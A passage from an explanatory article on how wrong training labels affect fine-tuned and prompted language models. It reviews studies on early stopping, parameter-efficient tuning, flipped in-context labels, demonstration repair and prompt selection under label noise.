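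The same tendency that kept BERT from fitting isolated errors also kept it from learning rare classes. On CoNLL03, it needed about 25 examples of a class to predict that class at all, and about 100 to predict it well. The models that Wang and colleagues compared with in-context learning had 16 labelled examples in total. The tasks and models differ, but with so few examples, a model may not learn the task before it fits the errors.

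*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in arithmetic. Its training data contained wrong sums, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answers to nearly all of these problems, although those answers had never appeared in their training data. The models later memorised the wrong answers, but their accuracy on new problems was still close to perfect at the end of training. Memorised errors therefore don't always spread to other inputs. Addition follows an exact rule, which may make it easier for a model to store a wrong answer as an isolated exception.

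*Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that early in fine-tuning on two news datasets with 20% noise, including AG News, BERT was about as confident on mislabelled examples as on correctly labelled ones. The paper interprets this as early memorisation, which seems to contradict the idea of a settling phase. But high confidence can also mean that BERT was sure of the true class. The loss is more informative because it depends on the probability BERT gives the recorded label. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) measured the loss on AG News with 70% symmetric noise and found that the losses of correct and wrong labels barely overlapped when BERT performed best.

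### When training stops

If accuracy peaks before the model memorises wrong labels, developers can stop training at the peak. In early stopping, they set aside part of the labelled data as a validation set, measure accuracy on it during training, and keep the version of the model that scores highest. Tänzer and colleagues used correctly labelled validation data, which a company with noisy labels may not have. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tested whether a validation set with the same noise as the training data would be good enough.

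They fine-tuned BERT on AG News, with 108,000 training articles in four classes, and on 21,246 IMDB film reviews. For comparison, they also let training run until the loss stopped falling. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data under symmetric noise:

| Dataset and noise rate | Trained until the loss converged | Stopped early on noisy validation data |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, clean | 94.1 | 94.4 |
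| AG News, 40% | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| AG News, 60% | 61.6 | 89.5 |
| AG News, 70% | 43.8 | 85.5 |
| IMDB, clean | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| IMDB, 20% | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| IMDB, 40% | 65.1 | 85.9 |
| IMDB, 45% | 59.0 | 80.1 |

At the company's noise rate of 20%, BERT lost 7.7 points on IMDB when it trained to convergence and 1.9 points when training stopped early, so about three quarters of the loss came from training too long. The score of 85.5 on AG News with 70% noise was possible because symmetric noise in four classes removes all information only at 75%.

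The fully trained IMDB models came close to copying their training labels. If similar reviews always had the same true class, a classifier that gave each new review the recorded label of a very similar training review would be right about 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the noise rate. At noise rates of 20%, 40% and 45%, that is 80%, 60% and 55%. BERT scored 86.3%, 65.1% and 59.0%.

A short calculation shows why wrong validation labels can still identify a good stopping point. With two classes and symmetric noise, a model with true accuracy a agrees with the noisy validation labels at the rate

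measured accuracy = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

The model with the highest true accuracy therefore also has the highest expected measured accuracy, although the gap between models shrinks. At ε = 0.2, true accuracies of 92.1% and 86.3% would appear as about 75.3% and 71.8%.

The method weakens as ε approaches 0.5. At 45% noise, a true difference of 5 points in accuracy appears as 0.5 points. The sampling error with 3,754 validation reviews is about 0.8 points, so the choice of stopping point is partly luck. This fits the results on IMDB, where accuracy at 45% noise had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over five runs. Correct validation labels would have raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points at that noise level, but by 0.1 points at 20% noise.

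The calculation also holds only if label errors don't depend on the text. Keyword rules make errors that do, and on two news datasets labeled by such rules, in Yorùbá and Hausa, early stopping changed accuracy by less than a point.

Much of fine-tuning's sensitivity to random errors comes from the length of training. This effect is large compared with the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, moving from fine-tuning to in-context learning roughly halved the slopes of the GPT-2 models, while early stopping cut BERT's loss on IMDB at 20% noise by three quarters. The comparison is rough because the datasets and noise rates differ, but a test of the two methods that doesn't report when fine-tuning stopped omits one of the main causes of its result.

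### How freely the model can change

If the gradient argument is right, a model with fewer adjustable numbers should also memorise less, since it has fewer ways to treat individual examples differently. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, tested this by training BERT in five ways on the same noisy labels. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they used adapters (small extra layers), BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants added inside each layer), and a version of prompt tuning that adds trained vectors at the input of every layer, not only in front of the text.

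They used SST-5, film-review sentences in five grades of sentiment, and BANKING77, customer queries in 77 classes. For each method they recorded the highest test accuracy at any point and the average over the last few epochs. With clean labels, all five methods scored between 52.7 and 53.6 on SST-5 and between 91.9 and 93.0 on BANKING77. With 60% symmetric noise the results were:

| Method | SST-5, peak | SST-5, last epochs | BANKING77, peak | BANKING77, last epochs |
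|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.9 | 35.5 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| Adapters | 47.2 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| BitFit | 48.1 | 43.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 47.7 | 45.7 | 83.2 | 77.2 |
| LoRA | 48.2 | 46.1 | 81.9 | 77.5 |

On SST-5 the peaks are within one point of each other, while the final averages differ by more than 10. The limit on trainable parameters mainly reduced the decline after the peak. On BANKING77 it also raised the peak, by 2 to 5 points. But developers can't count on reaching these peaks, because Kim and colleagues identified them using the correct test labels.

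At 20% noise, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning was smaller. On SST-5, full fine-tuning fell from 53.4 with clean labels to an average of 47.0 in the last epochs, while LoRA fell from 53.6 to 49.5.

In prompt tuning, training adjusted only the added vectors and a small classifier. On SST-5 with 60% label noise, prompt tuning scored 7.0 points lower than it did when trained on clean labels, while full fine-tuning scored 17.9 points lower. Keeping the model's weights fixed prevented more than half of the drop, but gradient descent on a few added vectors still took up wrong labels.

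Limited capacity also made it harder to learn from the correct labels. In Kim and colleagues' training curves, the loss on correctly labelled examples stayed well above its level in training on clean data alone. With 40% class-dependent noise on BANKING77, full fine-tuning peaked higher (66.9) than LoRA (64.5) or prompt tuning (61.6). On SST-5 with 60% noise, LoRA's lead in the last epochs was 0.9 points when errors depended on the text, compared with 10.6 when they did not.

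Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, found a similar trade-off in image models when they compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer. At 90% symmetric noise, training only the last layer gave steadier results, because full fine-tuning damaged features learned in pretraining. At 60% noise, full fine-tuning tended to score higher.

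### A test on generative models

BERT reads a whole text and outputs a class, whereas current assistants generate text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers three generative models, none of them recent: GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, from smallest to largest. Besides sentiment, it tested question answering and English-to-French translation, with 10,000 and 20,000 training examples. To create errors, the researchers replaced the correct answer with one from another question, or the correct translation with an unrelated French sentence.

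| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 |
| Question answering (F1) | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering (F1) | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 |

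The larger models' BLEU scores, which measure the overlap between a translation and a reference translation, fell very little. This may be because unrelated sentences don't support any single wrong answer. Flipped sentiment labels all support the same wrong answer, so at 40% noise the correct answer leads by only 60 to 40. By this reasoning, losses in question answering should also be small, but Qwen2 lost 18 points there.

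The study also tested capacity directly. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5 after full fine-tuning and 73.9 with LoRA, so LoRA gave no protection. This can fit Kim and colleagues' results. The researchers trained for only three epochs, whereas Kim and colleagues saw most of LoRA's advantage late in training. The researchers also flipped the labels with the greatest estimated influence on the model. When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, GPT-2 scored 82.3 instead of 75.5. Errors on influential examples may change what a model learns about the task in general, and limiting memorisation would do little to prevent that.

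All these figures should be read with wide margins of error. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the trained matrices. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 94% to 94.5% for the same seeds with clean labels. A single run at this noise rate is therefore not enough to judge how robust Llama-2 is.

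They also compared the internal states of models trained on clean and noisy labels, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the test examples the same way. Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds scored at least 0.89. With noisy labels, similarity to the clean model fell to between 0.11 and 0.42. The early layers changed little, and the later layers, which carry more information about the task, usually changed most. Attention patterns stayed fairly stable.

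Wrong labels changed the model internally even where its answer stayed the same. In Qwen2's last layer, at 40% noise on the sentiment task, similarity was 0.26 for reviews whose classification had changed and 0.61 for reviews whose classification had not. Test accuracy can therefore miss part of the effect of wrong labels.

A network that has learned a wrong label can still hold the correct one in its internal states. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained small classifiers on the internal states at each layer of BERT and other models to predict either the original or the wrong label of a mislabelled example. In some tasks, including SST-2 and TREC, the original label was easier to predict in earlier layers and the wrong label in later ones. The layer where the switch happened varied widely between tasks.

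### Robust losses, filtering and relabelling

Researchers have also changed the training procedure, for example by correcting the loss with the transition matrix T. The corrected loss multiplies the model's probabilities by T to predict which label an annotator would have recorded, then compares that prediction with the recorded label. If the model gives the true class 0.99 and ε is 0.2, the corrected prediction gives the wrong label a probability of 0.206 instead of 0.01. In the company's example, the total pull of the wrong labels falls from 198 to about 6, and that of the correct labels from 8 to about 6. The pulls now balance when the model gives the true class a probability close to 1, rather than 0.80.

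Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tested loss correction on AG News with 45% class-dependent noise, where all the mislabeled examples from a class get the same wrong label. Loss correction raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%, but they had supplied the true noise matrix, which a company wouldn't know. When the model had to learn the matrix during training, accuracy stayed at 88.9%. Researchers have also adapted robust losses to the preference data used to train reward models.

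Filtering works because wrongly labelled examples have high loss until the model memorises them. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, Kim and colleagues found that co-teaching raised the final average of full fine-tuning from 35.5 to 46.1. LoRA reached 46.1 without filtering. Co-teaching helps less when training already stops early. On AG News with 60% noise, for example, it raised BERT's accuracy only from 89.5 to 89.9.

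Relabelling replaces suspicious labels instead of dropping them. In *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a small model sorts the training examples into probably correct and probably wrong ones. A language model then relabels the probably wrong examples, using probably correct ones as demonstrations in its prompt, and the small model trains on the result. On TREC with 40% symmetric noise, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 87.5 to 96.6, close to the 97.2 it reached with clean labels. The best filtering method in the same comparison reached 89.8. ChatGPT alone scored only 72.0 on the test questions with ten-shot prompting, so the gain didn't come simply from copying a better classifier. Since the method also changes how the small model selects and learns from examples, these results don't show how much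 relabelling contributed.

### A small set of correct labels

Many of these methods need some correct labels to choose their settings, and those labels could be used as training data instead. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, compared the two uses on eight English datasets whose noisy labels came from automatic sources such as keyword rules. None of the methods they tested did much better than the noisy labels themselves without correct validation labels. All the methods improved when they had correct validation labels, but ordinary fine-tuning on the validation examples alone beat all of them in almost all cases.

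The full validation sets contained up to 12,000 examples, so a second test used fewer. With fewer than five correct examples per class, COSINE, one of the strongest methods, did better than fine-tuning on the correct examples. From about ten per class, fine-tuning did better on most of the text classification tasks, and 10 to 20 per class were often enough for it to match COSINE on the relation classification tasks. For named entity recognition, fine-tuning needed 50 correct sentences on CoNLL03 and 400 on a harder dataset, which is only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences that COSINE used.

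Zhu, Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the noisy labels first and then on the few correct ones. The elaborate methods barely beat this simple sequence, even when they too were followed by training on the correct examples. This held with only five correct examples per class.

For the company, 10 or 20 correct labels per class means checking 20 to 40 reviews. It shouldn't discard the other labels on this evidence, which comes from keyword rules whose errors follow patterns that a model can learn. If the company's 200 errors are random, the noisy labels are much more useful, as BERT's 92.1% on IMDB with early stopping suggests. The checked reviews would then be most useful for a final round of training or as a validation set.

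## Why wrong labels in a prompt often do less harm

Demonstrations in a prompt can show a model which task it faces, and they can also teach it a new mapping from inputs to labels. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" mostly show the task, because the model learned in pretraining which word goes with praise. Even if a few labels are wrong, the prompt still shows that the inputs are film reviews and that the answer is one of two words. If the labels were "A" and "B" instead, pretraining would give no hint which letter stands for praise. The model would have to learn this from the demonstrations, so most of them would need correct labels.

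### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels matter by replacing every label in the prompt with a random one. With two classes, about half of the random labels are still right by chance. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and 16 demonstrations per prompt. They tested each model with both a direct method, which computes the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which computes the probability of the text given each label.

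Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The smallest losses, 0.1 to 0.9 points, were for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on many tasks presented as demonstrations. In classification, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations over zero-shot prompting even when every label was wrong. GPT-J did worse, with its classification performance dropping by nearly 10% when all labels were wrong.

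Other changes to the prompt often lowered scores more than wrong labels did. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores with the direct method were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the task's real label set. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

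With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy there. Min and colleagues noted this and gave those results less weight.

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Yoo and colleagues objected that the averages hid large differences between datasets. They used the direct method on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. (Wang and colleagues later used the same slope with the opposite sign.) The average slope was about 0.31, so accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10 percentage points of noise. At that rate, the company's 20% noise would lower accuracy by about 6 points, and 50% noise would lower it by about 15, compared with the 2.6-point drop that Min and colleagues found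 for random labels.

The slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the latter for forum posts labelled for hate speech. Unequal class sizes may explain part of this. If most demonstrations carry the label "not hate", reversing the labels makes "hate" more common, and models tend to favour labels that appear often in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was smaller but still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.308 for GPT-J.

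They also proposed a measure that compares the damage from random labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

effect ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − zero-shot score)

Suppose a model scores 60 without demonstrations, 70 with correctly labelled ones and 66 with randomly labelled ones. The drop from random labels could be described as small, because it is only 4 points, or as large, because it is 40% of what the correctly labelled demonstrations added.

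The two sets of results are compatible. Yoo and colleagues found lower sensitivity with the channel method, which Min and colleagues had included in their averages. They also found that on most datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models struggled even with correct labels. A more detailed task description lowered sensitivity too, probably because the model then needed the demonstrations less to recognise the task.

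### A Bayesian illustration

A short, simplified calculation shows how a pretrained prior could protect a model from wrong labels, but it is not a finding about how language models work.

Suppose the model considers only two possibilities: the labels have their usual meaning, or "positive" and "negative" have swapped meanings. Before it reads any demonstrations, the odds are 99 to 1 for the usual meaning. It also treats each demonstration as correctly labelled with probability 0.8, whichever meaning applies. A favourable review labelled "positive" then has probability 0.8 under the usual meaning and 0.2 under the swapped one, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The same review labelled "negative" divides them by 4. After all the demonstrations, the odds for the usual meaning are

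99 × 4^(correct labels − wrong labels)

With 16 demonstrations, this gives:

| Wrong labels | Factor from the demonstrations | Final odds, usual to swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4⁸ = 65,536 | 6.5 million to 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 6 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/256 | 1 to 2.6 |
| 16 | 1/4¹⁶, about 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 to 43 million |

Four wrong labels do no harm here, because the 12 correct ones outweigh them. Eight wrong labels cancel the eight correct ones and leave the odds as they were after pretraining, which would explain why random labels can do so little harm. The swapped meaning becomes the more likely one only when at least ten of the 16 labels are wrong.

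In this calculation, a wrong label always divides the odds by 4, however high they already are. In fine-tuning, a wrong label produces a larger gradient as the model assigns more probability to the true class, and training repeats that label in every epoch.

With the labels "A" and "B", the prior odds would be 1 to 1, and eight wrong labels would make the two answers equally likely. Four wrong labels would still do no harm in the calculation, but only because the calculation allows two possibilities. A real model might consider many rules for unfamiliar labels, such as "A" standing for comedies, and each wrong label makes it harder to find the right one.

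The assumption that 80% of labels are correct would have to come from training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed on a small scale that training can have such an effect. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict numbers that followed a linear rule. Models that had seen random errors in the training labels did better on test prompts with large errors. But these models knew no language and had no prior about what the labels meant, so the experiment only supports the idea that training can make a model expect some wrong labels.

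### Reversed labels and larger models

The calculation predicts that a model will give up the usual meaning of its labels when nearly all the demonstrations contradict it. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) tested this by flipping a growing share of the labels in six two-class tasks. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and the test labels stayed correct. A model that ignored the flipped labels would keep its score, while one that followed them would fall below 50%.

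When every label in the prompt was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time but not always. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below chance. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance at every size, up to 175 billion parameters.

Small models may behave this way because they learn less from each demonstration, even if their prior is no stronger. If each label changed the odds by a factor of 1.1 instead of 4, 32 reversed labels would change them by a factor of only 21, and the usual meaning would still be favored by almost 5 to 1. Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiment with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" fits this explanation. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when they had to learn the labels' meanings from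 the demonstrations. On RTE, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM scored around chance with these labels, while the 540-billion-parameter version did much better.

Training after pretraining also matters. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy dropped as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning, never fell clearly below random guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models rely more on what the labels usually mean. But text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, followed the flipped labels even though OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, so the effect may depend on the kind of instruction tuning. The sizes of the InstructGPT models are not public, so the PaLM results are better evidence about the effect of model size.

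Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offered a theory of why size matters. They analysed a very simple transformer that learns a linear rule from M demonstrations and can use only r directions, or features, of the input. A larger r stands for a larger model. If the label errors are random with variance σ², they add about

r × σ² / M

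to the model's average squared error. With 16 demonstrations, a model that uses 4 features adds σ²/4, and a model that uses 16 features adds σ². Extra features help if they carry information about the answer. If they don't, the larger model only has more ways to pick up noise.

The theory explains why a larger model might be more sensitive to random errors, but not how it stops relying on a label's familiar meaning. The simple transformer trained on tasks that each had a new random rule, and no direction was more likely than its opposite, so it never learned a familiar meaning for the labels.

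Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, using 16 demonstrations and flipping a growing share of the labels. The larger models scored higher with clean labels, but their scores fell more as the noise rose. In another test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence next to each film review. The 13-billion-parameter model gave most of its attention to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This fits the theory, but the test compared only two models on one dataset.

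If most labels are correct, a larger model is still likely to be the better choice for the company. But because it is more sensitive to them, the labels are worth checking, especially if the errors might all go in the same direction.

### Many demonstrations

Most of these experiments used 16 or 32 demonstrations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested every number from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. They used Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. They also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct label, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it.

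With random labels, the probability that the models assigned to the correct label eventually fell as the prompts grew longer. In the longest SST-2 prompts, the largest Llama-2 model's log likelihood for the correct label was 0.51 lower with random labels than with correct ones, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower. Accuracy often changed less. Of the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-parameter one lost much accuracy on this dataset, although the accuracy of some Llama models fell close to chance.

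Min and colleagues had also varied the number of demonstrations and found that random labels usually lowered scores by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. However, the classification part of that test used MetaICL, which made little use of labels in any case. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

The Bayesian illustration can reproduce this pattern if we add a third possibility, that the labels are unrelated to the text. Suppose this possibility, like the swapped meaning, starts with odds of 1 to 99 against the usual meaning. Each label then has probability 0.5, regardless of the review. If half the labels are wrong, each pair of one correct and one wrong label has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the usual meaning, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the labels are meaningless. After 16 demonstrations, the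 usual meaning still leads by 2.8 to 1. After 32, the meaningless-label possibility leads by about 13 to 1, and the model would give "positive" and "negative" almost equal probabilities. It might still slightly favour the correct label, so its confidence would collapse before its accuracy.

At the company's noise rate, the calculation gives the opposite result. Four correct labels and one wrong one favour the hypothesis that the labels have their usual meaning over the hypothesis that they are meaningless by 2.6 to 1, so more demonstrations raise the probability the model assigns to the right rule. Long prompts become a problem when the labels are close to random or mostly reversed.

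The illustration wrongly predicts that a model would become almost certain of a swapped meaning if it saw enough reversed labels. Kossen and colleagues found that models did learn reversed labels, matching them more often than chance, including models that Jerry Wei and colleagues would probably have called small. But the models remained less certain than with the usual labels, and their certainty levelled off as the prompts grew longer. Instructions that explained the swap helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt held enough demonstrations.

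Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. This is reasonable given that the curves had flattened, but the prompts were already as long as the models allowed, so nobody could check whether more examples would close the gap.

The models could also learn rules that they couldn't have known from pretraining. Two of the researchers collected private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to decide who wrote each one. Almost all of the models did better than guessing. On a task like this, pretraining can't compensate for wrong labels, because the labels in the prompt are the model's only source for the rule.

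The position of wrong labels in the prompt matters too. Kossen and colleagues gave models prompts with equal numbers of normal and reversed labels, in different orders. The models leaned towards whichever labelling came last. Four wrong labels at the end of a prompt could therefore do more harm than four at the beginning, whereas the order makes no difference in the Bayesian calculation.

Kossen and colleagues did not test models fine-tuned on human feedback, or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their results therefore don't show how such models respond to hundreds of noisy demonstrations. Confavreux and colleagues tested newer models, but with correct labels.

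### Demonstrations that resemble the test input

Many systems choose demonstrations that resemble each new input, which usually helps because similar texts tend to have the same label. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did better with similar demonstrations than GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, did with random ones, on average over 15 classification tasks.

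The advantage of similar demonstrations depends on correct labels. When Margatina and colleagues replaced these demonstrations' labels with random ones, performance dropped markedly on almost all the datasets they tested, with RTE an exception. They did not examine why it dropped, but one explanation is that the model partly relies on the labels of the closest examples. If it copied only the closest example's label, then with 20% label noise it would copy a wrong label in 20% of cases. If it instead followed the majority of ten demonstrations with the same true class, five or more of their labels would be wrong in only about 3% of prompts.

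Kang and colleagues measured the effect at several noise rates. They flipped labels at random in the collection from which they retrieved demonstrations, then gave each model the ten examples most similar to the test input. The tasks were recognising paraphrases (MRPC), sentiment in five grades (SST-5) and hate speech in tweets. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Dataset | Clean | 20% noise | 50% noise |
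|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | MRPC | 70.3 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | SST-5 | 35.6 | 31.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Hate speech | 65.7 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | MRPC | 70.3 | 69.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | SST-5 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | Hate speech | 71.4 | 67.5 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MRPC | 72.3 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | SST-5 | 47.7 | 44.8 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Hate speech | 74.6 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

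At 20% noise, prompting with similar demonstrations loses 0.8 to 7.8 points. At the same noise rate on IMDB, BERT lost 1.9 points with early stopping and 7.7 without it. The datasets differ, but these results aren't evidence that prompting this way is much safer than fine-tuning with early stopping.

However, similar demonstrations don't always make a model sensitive to wrong labels. Ye and Mitchell also selected abstracts by similarity, and their prompted models lost at most 5.8 points between 10% and 50% noise. The models had to mark terms in a new text, so they couldn't simply copy the answer from a similar abstract.

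*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying more directly, in models fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations. The tasks were translation, writing database queries and converting sentences into a formal notation. Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the test input into the prompt, shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, and measured how closely the model's output matched an answer attached to an unrelated input. Models trained with similar demonstrations copied somewhat more than models trained with random ones. Training with a mixture of similar and random demonstrations reduced copying without making the models worse at using relevant examples. The study did not test noisy labels or copying in ordinary prompted models, so it is only indirect evidence that copying explains the losses.

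### When the prompt contains the answer

A model doesn't always copy a label from the prompt, even when that label is paired with the test input. In an experiment called Label-in-a-Haystack, Chochlakis and colleagues placed the test text and a label at the start of the demonstrations, then asked the model to classify the same text. The instructions told it to recognise emotions or moral concerns, not to copy. The prompts contained 5 to 75 demonstrations.

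GPT-3.5, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and a small version of GPT-4o copied the label in the prompt much less often when it was random than when it came from the dataset. On SemEval, a collection of texts labelled with 11 emotions, their answers were closer to the original labels, which they hadn't seen, than to the random ones in the prompt. Smaller models copied random labels more often. The effect was also weaker on GoEmotions, another emotion dataset, where even the stronger models accepted many random labels.

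Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models follow wrong labels more than small ones do. Their finding probably differs from the result above because more of their labels were wrong. In their most extreme test, every demonstration followed the same reversed rule. In the Label-in-a-Haystack test, one label was random and the others came from the dataset, so a model that had recognised the task had good evidence against the random label. In the Bayesian illustration, 16 labels with one wrong still favour the usual meaning by a factor of 4¹⁴.

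A model might also reject a label because it can't accept another person's view. Chochlakis and colleagues tested this with labels from individual annotators, some of whom disagreed substantially with each other. The models accepted the different annotators' labels at similar rates, and more often than random labels. They rejected labels that combined several annotators' answers more often than labels from single annotators.

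### Repairing the demonstrations

Developers can't retrain a model that they only prompt, but they can change the demonstrations. Kang and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, all of which used a correctly labelled tenth of the training data. They fine-tuned a BERT classifier on this clean tenth and used its output in four of the methods:

- **Correction** replaces every label with the classifier's answer.
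- **Weighting** writes "high" or "low" confidence next to each label.
- **Reordering** puts the doubtful demonstrations first, because models tend to rely more on later ones.
- **Selection** removes demonstrations whose labels the classifier considers unlikely.

The paper's own method, rectification, fine-tunes GPT-2 Large to read all ten demonstrations together and write corrected labels. It worked best overall. With GPT-Neo at 50% noise, it raised accuracy from 52.5 to 67.4 on MRPC, from 26.4 to 36.2 on SST-5 and from 50.3 to 64.0 on hate speech. At 20% noise, the gains were 3.0 to 7.8 points.

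Some of the other repairs reduced accuracy. On MRPC with clean labels, reordering lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3 to 52.7, and selection lowered it to 44.6. Kang and colleagues attribute these drops to errors by the BERT classifier.

All five methods need several hundred correct labels, from about 370 on MRPC to 900 on hate speech. A company with that many could retrieve its demonstrations from the clean examples alone. Kang and colleagues do not compare their method with this approach, so it is unclear how much their method adds.

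Chochlakis and colleagues used Label-in-a-Haystack to repair labels, replacing a label whenever the language model did not copy it. In a small study, six colleagues tended to prefer the replacements from GPT-4 and the small GPT-4o. The benefit for training was less clear. A BERT-based classifier trained on the repaired labels scored 0.680 on SemEval, compared with 0.689 for the original labels. It scored higher, at 0.692, only when the researchers also repaired the test labels. The 0.680 may understate the benefit of the repair if the original test labels contain errors, and the 0.692 may overstate it if the language model has its own biases. Correct test labels from independent annotators would be needed to settle this.

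## Prompt optimisation with noisy labels

In the simplest kind of prompt optimisation, a program scores candidate prompts against the labels, so wrong labels affect later answers only through the choice of prompt. In soft prompt tuning, wrong labels enter the training loss, as they do in fine-tuning.

### Scoring prompts against noisy labels

*Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) describes a simple prompt search for classifying social science texts. The search starts from any reasonable instruction, such as a request to classify messages as hateful or non-hateful, and a language model rephrases the instruction over 15 generations. The best remaining prompt is then used to label the rest of the data.

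With two classes and symmetric noise, the scores follow the same formula as noisy validation data in early stopping:

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

At ε = 0.2, a prompt with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74% on average, and one with 85% scores 71%, so a 5-point lead shrinks to 3 points. Even a perfect prompt would score only 80%, so the company shouldn't reject a prompt because its score looks low.

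A smaller lead takes more reviews to detect. Suppose both prompts are right on 80% of reviews, only the better one on 10%, only the worse one on 5%, and neither on the last 5%. If the optimiser scores both on the same reviews, their scores can differ only on the 15% where their answers differ. Label noise doesn't change that share, so the random variation in the difference stays almost the same while the average difference falls to 0.6 times its original size. The optimiser therefore needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many reviews. For the lead to equal two standard errors, it needs about 240 correctly labelled reviews or 660 noisy ones. If it scored each prompt on a separate sample, it would need about 350 correctly labelled reviews or 1,770 noisy ones per prompt.

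The company's 1,000 reviews are enough for this choice, but some optimisers use smaller samples. With 100 reviews, the chance of choosing the worse prompt is roughly 10% with clean labels and 22% at ε = 0.2. That mistake would lower the company's accuracy by 5 points, since at worst a noisy score leads the optimiser to select another prompt from the same list.

If errors depend on the text or the true class, a prompt that copies the annotators' errors can win instead.

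### Why a choice among prompts limits overfitting

A search through many prompts will find some that score well by luck. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, start from a standard result that limits this effect. If an optimiser tests K prompts, fixed in advance, on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every prompt satisfies

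error on new examples ≤ error on the n examples + √((log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

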